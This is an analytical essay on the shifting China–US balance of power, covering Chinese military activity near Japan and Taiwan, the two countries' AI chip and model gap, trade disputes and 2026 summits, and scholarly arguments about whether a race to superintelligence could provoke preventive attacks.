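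Chinese activity near Japan increased by several measures. UA.News' *Japan scrambled fighter jets 94 times over Chinese aircraft* reports how often Japanese fighters took off to meet Chinese aircraft. Gulf News' *Japan says it told China survey ship to leave Tokyo's economic waters* reports how many surveys Chinese ships carried out without approval in Japan's exclusive economic zone, where Japan controls scientific research.

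| Activity | 2026 | Earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese military aircraft near Taiwan, January to early November | 2,335 | About 4,570 in 2025 and 4,320 in 2024 |
| Japanese scrambles against Chinese aircraft, April to October | 379 | 223 in 2025 |
| Unapproved Chinese surveys in Japan's zone | 14 by early October | 6 in all of 2025, and one or two in the three years before |

Japanese scrambles against Chinese aircraft rose from 25 in October 2025 to 94 in October 2026. The count depends on Japanese decisions as well as Chinese flights, and one scramble may meet several aircraft, but a change in Japanese practice is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Sputnik's *日本：中國海警船在釣魚島附近連續航行中斷，或與颱風有關* (2026) reports from Japanese figures that Chinese coast guard ships also stayed near the Senkakus for 74 days in a row. They left on 21 October, probably because of a typhoon.

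The number of Chinese military aircraft reported around Taiwan varied widely in November 2026, while naval ships were a constant presence. 黃 (2026), in *共軍11月4度聯合警巡 投票日未見共機*, added up the Taiwanese defence ministry's daily reports for 1–29 November. They list 317 aircraft in total, but 19 of the 29 reports list fewer than ten. The highest daily figure, 49 aircraft, was a record for 2026 but well below the 153 that Taiwan counted in one day during a Chinese exercise in October 2024. Every report listed between six and 12 Chinese naval ships. On 27 November, China sent 30 aircraft on a joint patrol with its navy. The ministry detected no Chinese aircraft the next day, when Taiwan held local elections.

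Chinese and Philippine coast guards have clashed repeatedly in the South China Sea. On 28 October 2026 Joseph Wu, the head of Taiwan's National Security Council, published a map of Chinese vessels across the region. It showed more than 30 naval ships and nearly 20 from the coast guard and other agencies, mostly in the East and South China Seas and east of Taiwan and the Philippines. The map covers only one day, so it shows how widely China deploys its ships but not whether it deploys more than before.

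### Frequency and the risk of war

None of these counts measures how much risk of war China's leaders will accept. If each routine flight had a one-in-100,000 chance of starting a war, 5,000 flights would carry a total risk of about 5%, and half as many would carry about 2.5%. A single attempt to blockade Taiwan, with a one-in-ten chance of war, would be more dangerous than all 5,000 flights combined. The number of flights could therefore fall in a year when leaders became more willing to risk war, or rise while they remained cautious.

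Routine activity can still change what each side accepts. On 27 November, 26 of the 30 Chinese aircraft crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait or its extension. The line is an unofficial boundary that both air forces mostly respected until about 2020. Chinese aircraft now cross it so often that no single flight looks like a major challenge, but together the flights have largely ended its role as a boundary.

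Only the most dangerous encounters can show whether China has become more willing to risk war. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan Valley, on their disputed border, and 20 Indians died. In June 2024 Chinese coast guard crews with knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats at Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. Weeks earlier, the Philippine president had warned that a deliberate act that killed a Filipino would come very close to an act of war. The United States has a treaty to defend the Philippines, so the Chinese government was accepting some risk of a wider conflict. But nobody fired a shot in either clash, and China did not follow up with a larger attack.

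David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan argue that China is largely satisfied with the existing order. According to Asia Times, they call the American belief in an aggressive China "dangerously wrong". A critic in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) replies that even if China's aims have not changed, its "operational tempo and risk tolerance have risen as its capabilities have grown". There is strong evidence of a faster tempo at sea, but the evidence of greater risk tolerance comes from a handful of clashes. By Fravel's count, China took larger military risks in the 1950s and 1960s, when it fought India and ambushed troops from the nuclear-armed Soviet Union.

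### Why has China become more active?

China's greater capabilities explain much of the change. A country with few large ships can't patrol distant islands for 74 days in a row, however confident its leaders are. But if capabilities were the only cause, such activity should have grown steadily, and it didn't. China used no coercion in the South China Sea between 2000 and 2006, while its navy was improving, and its flights near Taiwan fell by half in 2026, though its air force hadn't shrunk.

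China's reactions to other states explain the timing better. Fravel (2016) argues in *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands* that China took a low-key approach to the islands before 2010. It escalated after Japan detained a Chinese trawler captain and again after Japan bought three of the islands in 2012, because both moves threatened China's already weak claim.

The pattern continued in 2025 and 2026. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan might intervene if China attacked Taiwan, and Japan's relations with China collapsed. A Japanese coast guard spokesman said that unapproved Chinese surveys surged around the time Japan and the Philippines announced talks on their maritime boundary in May 2026.

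China describes its behaviour as a reaction too. *CCG counters harassment by Japan around Diaoyu Dao* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes tension near the islands to Japanese provocation. On 26 November 2026 Chinese ships approached a Japanese fishing boat there, the fifth such approach of the year, and each government accused the other of intruding (The Straits Times' *Japan, China trade accusations over ships near disputed islands* (2026)). Both Fravel and Zhang rely partly on Chinese documents and memoirs, whose writers had reason to present Chinese moves as defensive. Neighbours may also be arming and forming partnerships because China has grown, in which case China is reacting to moves that its own growth prompted.

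China can also gain from reacting to another country's actions. After Japan bought the islands in 2012, China responded with regular patrols within 12 nautical miles of them. Fravel says the patrols strengthened China's position, and China has continued them long after the purchase.

Xi's leadership is another explanation, and *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy, with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command* (Stevens, 2025) treats Xi's politics as central. Xi openly moved away from Deng's advice, and China built islands and declared the air defence zone under his leadership. But China had resumed coercion in the South China Sea five years before he became leader in November 2012, and it began the Senkaku patrols two months before. Xi seems to have gone further in a direction China had already taken.

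The argument that confidence made China more assertive rests mainly on the years after 2008. Ping and Chan (2025), in *China's Assertiveness and the Indo-Pacific Response*, argue that the Communist Party's success in handling the financial crisis made it surer of its model of government, and that this confidence led to a more assertive foreign policy. In Zhang's data, however, coercion returned in 2007, before the crisis could have had this effect. Confidence may still have shaped how far China went afterwards, since building islands and keeping up patrols required leaders to believe that the United States would not stop them. The United States largely didn't, which gave China's leaders a reason to expect the same response next time.

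## How strong do Beijing and Washington now believe they are?

China has a larger manufacturing sector than the United States and a larger economy at purchasing power parity. It trails in GDP at market exchange rates, military spending, nuclear weapons and AI. Leaders in either capital can therefore find evidence that their country is ahead or that it is falling behind. The economic figures below come from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and the military ones from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

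| Measure | China | United States | China relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2025 | $19.4 trillion | $30.6 trillion | 63% |
| GDP at purchasing power parity, 2025 | $41.0 trillion | $30.6 trillion | 134% |
| Manufacturing output, 2024 | About $4.7 trillion | About $2.9 trillion | About 160% |
| Military spending, 2024 | $314 billion (estimate) | $997 billion | 31% |
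| Nuclear warheads in military stockpiles, January 2025 | About 600 | About 3,700 | 16% |

None of these ratios is between 80% and 120%, so a researcher who defined parity as that range would not find it on any of the five measures.

At market exchange rates, China's GDP fell from about three-quarters of US GDP in 2021 to less than two-thirds in 2025, partly because prices rose much faster in the United States and the yuan weakened. But over the same four years China's nuclear arsenal grew from about 350 warheads to about 600, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. Military budgets understate China's strength near its own coast, because soldiers and ships cost less in China and the United States spreads its forces around the world.

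### The balance in AI

The United States has a very large lead in the computing power that AI needs. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They identified the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which shows roughly how much power the computers can use. They then estimated which Huawei chips filled the buildings, and put the site's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

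The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top end is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site should reach 141,000 in early 2028. The 7% figure compares just two sites, though, and a country can also spread its chips over many smaller ones.

Chip production gives a better idea of the gap between the two countries. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's flagship chip has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia's total output of computing power is roughly 25 times Huawei's. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. One obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if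 Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

China trails America by much less in AI models than in chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September 2026 estimate that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind the leaders, and reports that the lag could grow to nine months. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the best public American model scored 65 in late November and the best Chinese model scored 47. Chinese labs have kept close partly by renting American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Many observers believe the labs also train their models on the output of American models, though several labs deny it. American companies and officials are now trying to cut off the access that both methods require.

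Yew and Wen (2026) think China's advantage in electricity could help it narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). China also builds quickly. The Envision Group completed the first 120 megawatts of a site in Inner Mongolia in less than a year, at about a fifth of the cost of comparable American projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. But more power cannot make up for a 25-fold difference in chip output.

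Chinese state media give a more flattering picture. *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (Global Times, August 2026) called the same Envision campus the world's largest single AI computing facility, with room for a million processors. That description seems to rest on planned capacity, since Envision does not expect to finish the 800 megawatts until the end of 2027. A leader who relied on such reports would overestimate China's position.

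### A rising East and a declining West

Chinese leaders have claimed before that history was moving in their favor. In November 1957, weeks after Sputnik, Mao Zedong told a communist gathering in Moscow that the East wind was prevailing over the West wind. The following August his artillery began shelling Jinmen again.

Since late 2017 Xi Jinping has spoken of "changes unseen in a century". In January 2021, when China had largely contained Covid-19 and a mob had just stormed the US Capitol, he told officials that "time and momentum are on our side". Other officials began using the phrase "the East is rising and the West is declining". But in October 2022 Xi warned the Communist Party congress of "dangerous storms", and in March 2023 he accused the United States of leading a Western effort to contain China. His speeches combine confidence about the long run with worry about the next few years.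 In the bargaining model, a leader who holds both views has reason to wait, unless he comes to think that containment will work.

Not all Chinese scholars share the official optimism. Yan Xuetong, who studies international relations at Tsinghua University, complained in 2022 that students born after 2000 looked down on other countries and thought China could easily achieve its aims abroad.

Leaders of the Chinese technology industry disagree about how strong China is in AI. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a 2025 claim that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome American restrictions and that Chinese models rivalled American ones. In January 2026, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* described a more sober mood. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three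 to five years at no more than 20%. Each side had an interest in what it said, because Huawei wants customers to trust its chips and a lab short of chips gains by stressing the shortage.

A lag in the most advanced models may also trouble the Chinese government less than Americans assume. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks). If Chan is right, they may judge their progress by factories and exports and feel strong even while behind on benchmarks.

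### American confidence and anxiety

American officials have become more willing to call China an equal. The White House's December 2025 National Security Strategy described the two economies as near-peers. American intelligence agencies seem more worried about China than the president sounds in public. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) cites a leaked assessment that China was using the American and Israeli war against Iran to gain ground on the United States diplomatically, militarily and economically.

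President Trump is confident that the United States leads in AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan says this confidence gives Trump more room to approve discussions with China. Here, believing his country was strong made Trump more willing to talk, just as parity made Brezhnev more willing in the 1970s.

Many other Americans doubt that the lead is safe. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that Chinese models have stayed months behind on general benchmarks while people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or winning. She asked people there how large a lead would let the United States slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She blames a habit of treating Chinese plans as achievements and resources as capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry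 uses almost two-thirds of it.

Qian makes a strong case that Americans underrate their lead in models. But an unexpected advance could quickly erase a lead of a few months, so some of the anxiety is reasonable. Her argument also implies that better measurements will not calm people who fear what benchmarks don't measure.

### What public statements reveal

Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders privately think, because leaders who feel weak often have as much reason to sound strong as leaders who feel strong. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to feel strong or weak. If governments that feel strong boast 90% of the time and those that feel weak boast 70% of the time, a boast raises the probability that this government feels strong from 50% to only 56%.

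Actions that risk serious harm to a government reveal more about how strong it feels than statements or low-risk actions do. Suppose 60% of governments that feel strong would cut off a valuable export, but only 20% of those that feel weak would. If a government initially seemed equally likely to feel strong or weak, seeing it cut off the export would raise the probability that it feels strong from 50% to 75%. But this inference can fail, because governments sometimes take great risks when they expect to grow weaker, as Japan did when it attacked the United States in 1941.

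Chinese slogans are also weak evidence of belief because officials repeat the leader's phrases to show loyalty. In Washington, a president may call the American lead commanding to claim credit for it, while an official who wants a larger budget or tighter export controls may call the same lead fragile. Private records such as the Polish minutes of Khrushchev's 1958 conversation would be far better evidence, but nothing comparable is public for Xi or Trump.

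### The trade confrontation of 2025

The 2025 fight over tariffs and rare earths tested both governments' beliefs about their economic strength. In April, Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China raised its own to 125% and began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford briefly closed a factory in Chicago. In May, both governments cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points.

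Chinese export controls helped press the United States into backing down, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China also dominates production of several other minerals, with 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in semiconductors, and about 80% of its natural graphite. It had already banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, in response to American restrictions on chips.

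China pressed harder after this success. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced much broader export controls, which would have required licences even for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff. He and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to suspend both sides' newest measures for a year. Trump also halved a separate 20% tariff he had imposed over fentanyl.

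The October controls are fairly good evidence that China was emboldened, because they went far beyond April's and came after China had seen the earlier ones work. But China was also responding to a new American restriction, and it suspended the controls within three weeks in return for relief from that restriction. It may have intended them mainly as something to trade away. China therefore seems more likely to have learned what it could demand than to have stopped caring about the risks.

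The United States learned that it could not raise tariffs on China without putting its own factories at risk, and for a time it eased its pressure. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

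Both countries weaken their leverage by using it. Each time China withholds minerals, other governments have more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere, and each American restriction on chips gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei. But new mines and chip plants take years to build, so neither government's window of opportunity is closing yet.

### Three summits in 2026

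Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May, the first visit by an American president since 2017. CNA's *Xi’s ‘Thucydides’ Trap’ warning during summit with Trump revives debate* reports that Xi asked in his opening remarks whether the two countries could "overcome the 'Thucydides' Trap'". Xi had used the phrase in Seattle in 2015, when he denied that such a trap existed but warned that great powers could create one through repeated miscalculation. Allison told CNA that Xi understands the trap's lesson deeply and that China increasingly believes it deserves a bigger place in the world.

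Xi then announced that the two countries would build a relationship of "constructive strategic stability" for the next three years and beyond. According to TRT World, China explained this as putting cooperation first and keeping competition manageable. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also uses the phrase "strategic stability", but adds that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity" and focuses on trade deals. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) concludes that the two governments meant different things by stability.

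The formula could help China hold on to its gains from 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan, a Decent Peace at the Trump-Xi Summit*, the China specialist Rush Doshi suggests that Xi wanted a favourable truce that would outlast Trump's presidency. China could then call later American moves, including steps to deter a conflict, violations of the truce. Doshi's interpretation implies that Xi was confident about the present but less sure of the next American president. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and judged that strategic competition had not changed.

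In September, Xi answered his own question from May, saying at the White House that "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome" (Wang, 2026, *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*). He added that China's "great rejuvenation" and making America great again could go hand in hand. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xi's use of Allison's phrase is hard to interpret. It could express real concern about war, but it also presents China as the rising power and implies that the United States should make room for it.

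The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after the US Commerce Department had announced a rule restricting "remote access" to American chips, meaning the renting of their computing power over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the United States as the global leader in the technology and presents the rule as closing a way around existing controls. The rule took effect on the day the leaders met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

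Under the rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, except those to some American-owned buyers.

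China's commerce ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. Xi nevertheless met Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for a foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Xi's warmth was meant to stop further export controls. She thinks Chinese officials blamed the new rule on divisions inside the American government and hoped Trump would restrain its other members. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned against "excessive illusions", saying the summit would not change America's decision to compete with China.

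Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. The Chinese version of the formula now included the American terms "fairness" and "reciprocity", but put "respect" before them. This wording suggests that China wanted recognition of its rank as well as a calmer relationship. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Trump also said that both countries are very strong. The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held the first three-way summit of their countries' leaders. The Romanian article *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa* (2026) reports that they signed a joint statement on strategic stability.

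Five days later China chose not to use one of its strongest means of putting pressure on the United States. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China would keep its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States suspended until 27 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) explains that China was waiting to see how strictly the United States would enforce the chip rule, and that Xi wanted stable relations before a party leadership congress in 2027.

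China had a new grievance and the same leverage this time, so its restraint counts against the idea that success in 2025 made it generally bolder. But a two-month extension leaves the threat in place. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January. In early December Trump said that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)), which would be their fourth meeting since May.

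### Could AI embolden the United States?

The United States, the established power, leads in AI, so it could be the state emboldened by new strength, although discussions of power transitions usually focus on overconfidence in the rising state. This would not be unusual, since dominant powers started wars more often than rising ones in Lebow's count, and nuclear weapons made the United States bolder after 1945.

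The November chip rule looks more like the act of a leading power worried that China will catch up than of one confident in its strength. The United States imposed it days before a summit and despite the lesson of 2025, which might suggest confidence, but a government certain of its lead would have less need to stop Chinese companies from renting a few hundred chips. Domestic politics also mattered. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned in a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy, and the Democrats had won control of Congress and were promising to examine export controls closely.

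If fear drives American policy, restrictions should tighten when Chinese models improve and ease when they fall behind. If confidence drives it, the United States should demand more as its lead widens, including on issues largely unrelated to AI, such as Taiwan. By China's account, however, Trump repeated in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence.

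## Could advanced AI make a power transition more dangerous?

Organski thought automation might prolong the lead of mature nations, and advanced AI could widen that lead very quickly. Suppose it raised American growth to 20% a year while China's economy grew at 5%. China's GDP at market exchange rates would fall from 63% of America's to about 32% in five years. If American growth were 3%, the figure would rise to about 69%. No large economy has grown at 20%, but some forecasts of AI-driven growth imply something like it. A challenger in this position would expect to fall further behind the dominant power, and would have the motive for preventive war that theorists usually attribute to the leader.

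AI could affect four factors that the danger of a power shift depends on. Three come from the bargaining model: the size of the shift, its speed, and whether the state that gains can promise restraint. The fourth, from Debs and Monteiro's work, is whether rivals can see the shift coming.

| What matters | How AI could increase the danger | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shift | One state might gain a decisive strategic advantage | Nuclear deterrence may survive |
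| Speed | AI that helps to build better AI could widen a small lead | Armies and companies take years to adopt new technology |
| Visibility | Outsiders cannot see algorithms or unreleased models | Large data centres are hard to hide |
| Promises | An overwhelmingly strong state could break its word safely | Some measures might make breaking it costly |

Most of the debate is about whether the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all its rivals. Superintelligence is AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

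### The argument for attacking first

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme to build AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters fear that China will otherwise build AGI first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind that fear but argue that those same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons, and that governments know this and care most about survival. On these assumptions, a rival would have to act before a US superintelligence project succeeded, because afterwards its own nuclear weapons would no longer protect it. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would prefer a limited war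 to a nuclear exchange. Katzke and Futerman call this a pre-emptive attack, but by the usual definition it would be preventive.

They argue that a state could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race them. The state might keep the project secret, but the data centres, power supplies and researchers involved would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but that would require a race too close to leave time for safety work. Spying makes the project even less attractive, because rivals who can steal the results can keep pace, and rivals who cannot have more reason to attack.

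Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer mutual restraint but would race if it expected the other to. The dangers of racing they consider include losing control of the AI and the possibility that whoever controlled it could end democracy at home. The table shows their illustrative payoffs for one of the countries.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
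|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement. The result depends heavily on how much a government thinks it would gain by winning alone. If winning were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever its rival did. In a mathematical model of the race from RAND, an American research organisation, the decision also depends on the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks.

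*The Manhattan Trap* is a good reply to people who want a race because they expect a decisive advantage. It does not show that an attack is likely, because Katzke and Futerman assume its main premises for the sake of argument.

### Would AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon thinks it very unlikely. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a state would need to either destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons before they could be used or build a nearly perfect defence.

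To have a 90% chance of destroying all of China's 600 or so warheads, an attacker would need a 99.98% chance of destroying each one, assuming the chances were equal and independent. Many warheads share a submarine or a base, so the figure is only illustrative, but it shows how few failures an attacker could tolerate. Fearon adds that the attack would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Even a very capable AI would still rely on sensors and missiles that can fail.

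The target could also respond by adding decoys, moving its launchers at random or cutting its control systems off from outside networks. A missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. Russia has already reacted to American missile defences by developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

If Fearon is right, even an enormous economic lead would not let one state conquer another that has nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, but its weapons protect it from invasion. AI could still help a state win something its rival values less than survival. Fearon's example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which better targeting disables American forces at the start. He compares such a conflict to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more nuclear risk. A state that cares more about the outcome can therefore hold out against one with better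 weapons.

This argument sets no limit on how intelligent AI might become, which makes it more convincing than a forecast that progress will stall. It is less reassuring about the transition itself, because new launchers and control systems take years to build. A state that feared temporary weakness might put its weapons on higher alert or consider attacking while it still could. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could be dangerous.

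A mistaken belief in a decisive advantage could also lead to war. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that what leaders expect from AGI matters more for stability than how fast it arrives. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to AGI. It reports that those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

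This creates a difficulty for people who want to warn governments about AI. Clark (2025) points out in issue 430 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, that convincing leaders AI is powerful may make them more willing to use force over it. Keeping them ignorant would hardly be safer, because they might then reach the same belief suddenly during a crisis.

### Would an attack work?

A government that feared a rival's AI would still need to know what to strike and when. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing. Epoch AI could only roughly estimate the computing power of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, and even an exact figure would not have shown how capable the resulting models were. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, the worst case is that a government attacks a rival it wrongly suspects of having a hidden project.

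Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to use the threat of attack to promote stability. As Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that great powers will use cyberattacks, or even strikes on computing and energy facilities, to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) compares it to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would combine this deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from rogue groups and to strengthen the country's own economy and armed forces.

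The idea resembles Debs and Monteiro's argument about visible weapons programmes, since a government that expects rivals to sabotage its project has little reason to start it. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak, because nuclear retaliation would follow an unmistakable attack, while rivals would have to sabotage a project before any attack, based on an estimate of the threat. They might be too late if they waited for proof, but acting too early would mean attacking an ordinary commercial project.

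In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, argues for mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, and would try neither to win the race nor to slow it down. According to Clark, RAND's study of preventive attack recommends dispersed and hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that a rival would gain little by striking any one.

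Resilience conflicts with deterrence by sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal depends on each side's data centres remaining vulnerable, but spreading them out would protect a dangerous project along with the harmless ones. A rival might also see the dispersal under way and strike before it was complete. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would cost very little, so a state might try them even with a low chance of success, especially if its victim could not prove who was responsible.

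The case for attacking a rival's AI project depends heavily on whether the attack would succeed. Suppose a government thinks an attack carries a 10% risk of nuclear war, and regards nuclear war as no worse than losing its independence. If it attacks and fails, it still risks losing its independence.

| Chance that the strike stops the project | Risk of losing independence above which attacking looks better |
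|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% |

A rival that could rebuild quickly would therefore be much less tempting to attack. The calculation also leaves out negotiation and assumes that leaders can estimate these risks, which they probably can't.

RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers similar factors: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. It concludes from three scenarios that war is unlikely in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one.

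That finding fits the earlier account of windows of opportunity. A state that already had AGI would know its advantage was real, might have better weapons because of it, and would expect to lose the advantage once others caught up. A state that was behind would have to act on a forecast and with weaker tools. By this reasoning, the United States would be the more likely attacker if it kept its lead in AI.

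### Could the leading state promise restraint?

Rivals would have less reason to attack if they trusted the leading state not to exploit its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. It focuses on the extreme fear that a country with overwhelming AI would threaten the survival of others.

AI makes the commitment problem worse in two ways. First, the prospect of losing trade or reputation restrains governments today, but it might matter little to a government that AI had made far richer and stronger. Second, a government's intentions can change. Even if rivals trusted the current president, they might not trust the next one, or they might expect the chance of domination to corrupt both presidents.

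In Patell and Guest's model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and rivals cannot tell which. A pledge prevents war only if an aggressive United States would lose at least as much by breaking it as it could gain by domination. If domination is worth 100 and breaking the pledge means losing 20, an aggressive government would make the pledge, wait until it had its advantage and then break it. Spending heavily in advance to show good faith would not help, because an aggressive government has even more reason than a restrained one to gain time.

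| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges and more congressional control over war | Leaders would pay a political price for breaking their word | Voters may not punish an attack that succeeds |
| Sovereignty rules for AI models | Models would refuse to help threaten another state's survival | Developers cannot yet make models obey reliably |
| Escrow | The United States would place AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them | A much stronger United States might take them back |
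| "Active shields" | Weapons would work only in response to an attack | Rivals would need to know that no other weapons existed |
| Automatic penalties | A first strike would disable American assets, such as military data centres | A false alarm could trigger the penalty |

Patell and Guest think the United States could start on the first two measures fairly soon, but would need several such measures together. Their details would matter. One earlier bill in Congress applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were expected to last more than a week, so it might not have covered an AI-enabled first strike, which could be over sooner and involve no troops. New restrictions could also alarm rivals, who might infer that the United States already had the weapons it was promising not to use.

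They call the other three measures speculative and admit that all three are far outside what is politically possible today. Escrow is the most practical of the three because American companies could keep using the chips remotely while another country held them. But the November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies shows how reluctant the American government is to give up control of computing power.

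Patell and Guest argue that partial reassurance would help most if rivals were unsure about the threat. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. Suppose the rival gives the first a 50% chance, and each of the others a 50% chance if the ones before it are true. It then sees a 12.5% risk of losing its independence (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If attacking looks better when that risk is above 10%, as in the first row of the earlier table, the rival attacks. If it were persuaded that the chance of the United States misusing its advantage was only 35%, the total risk would fall to 8.75%, and it would wait.

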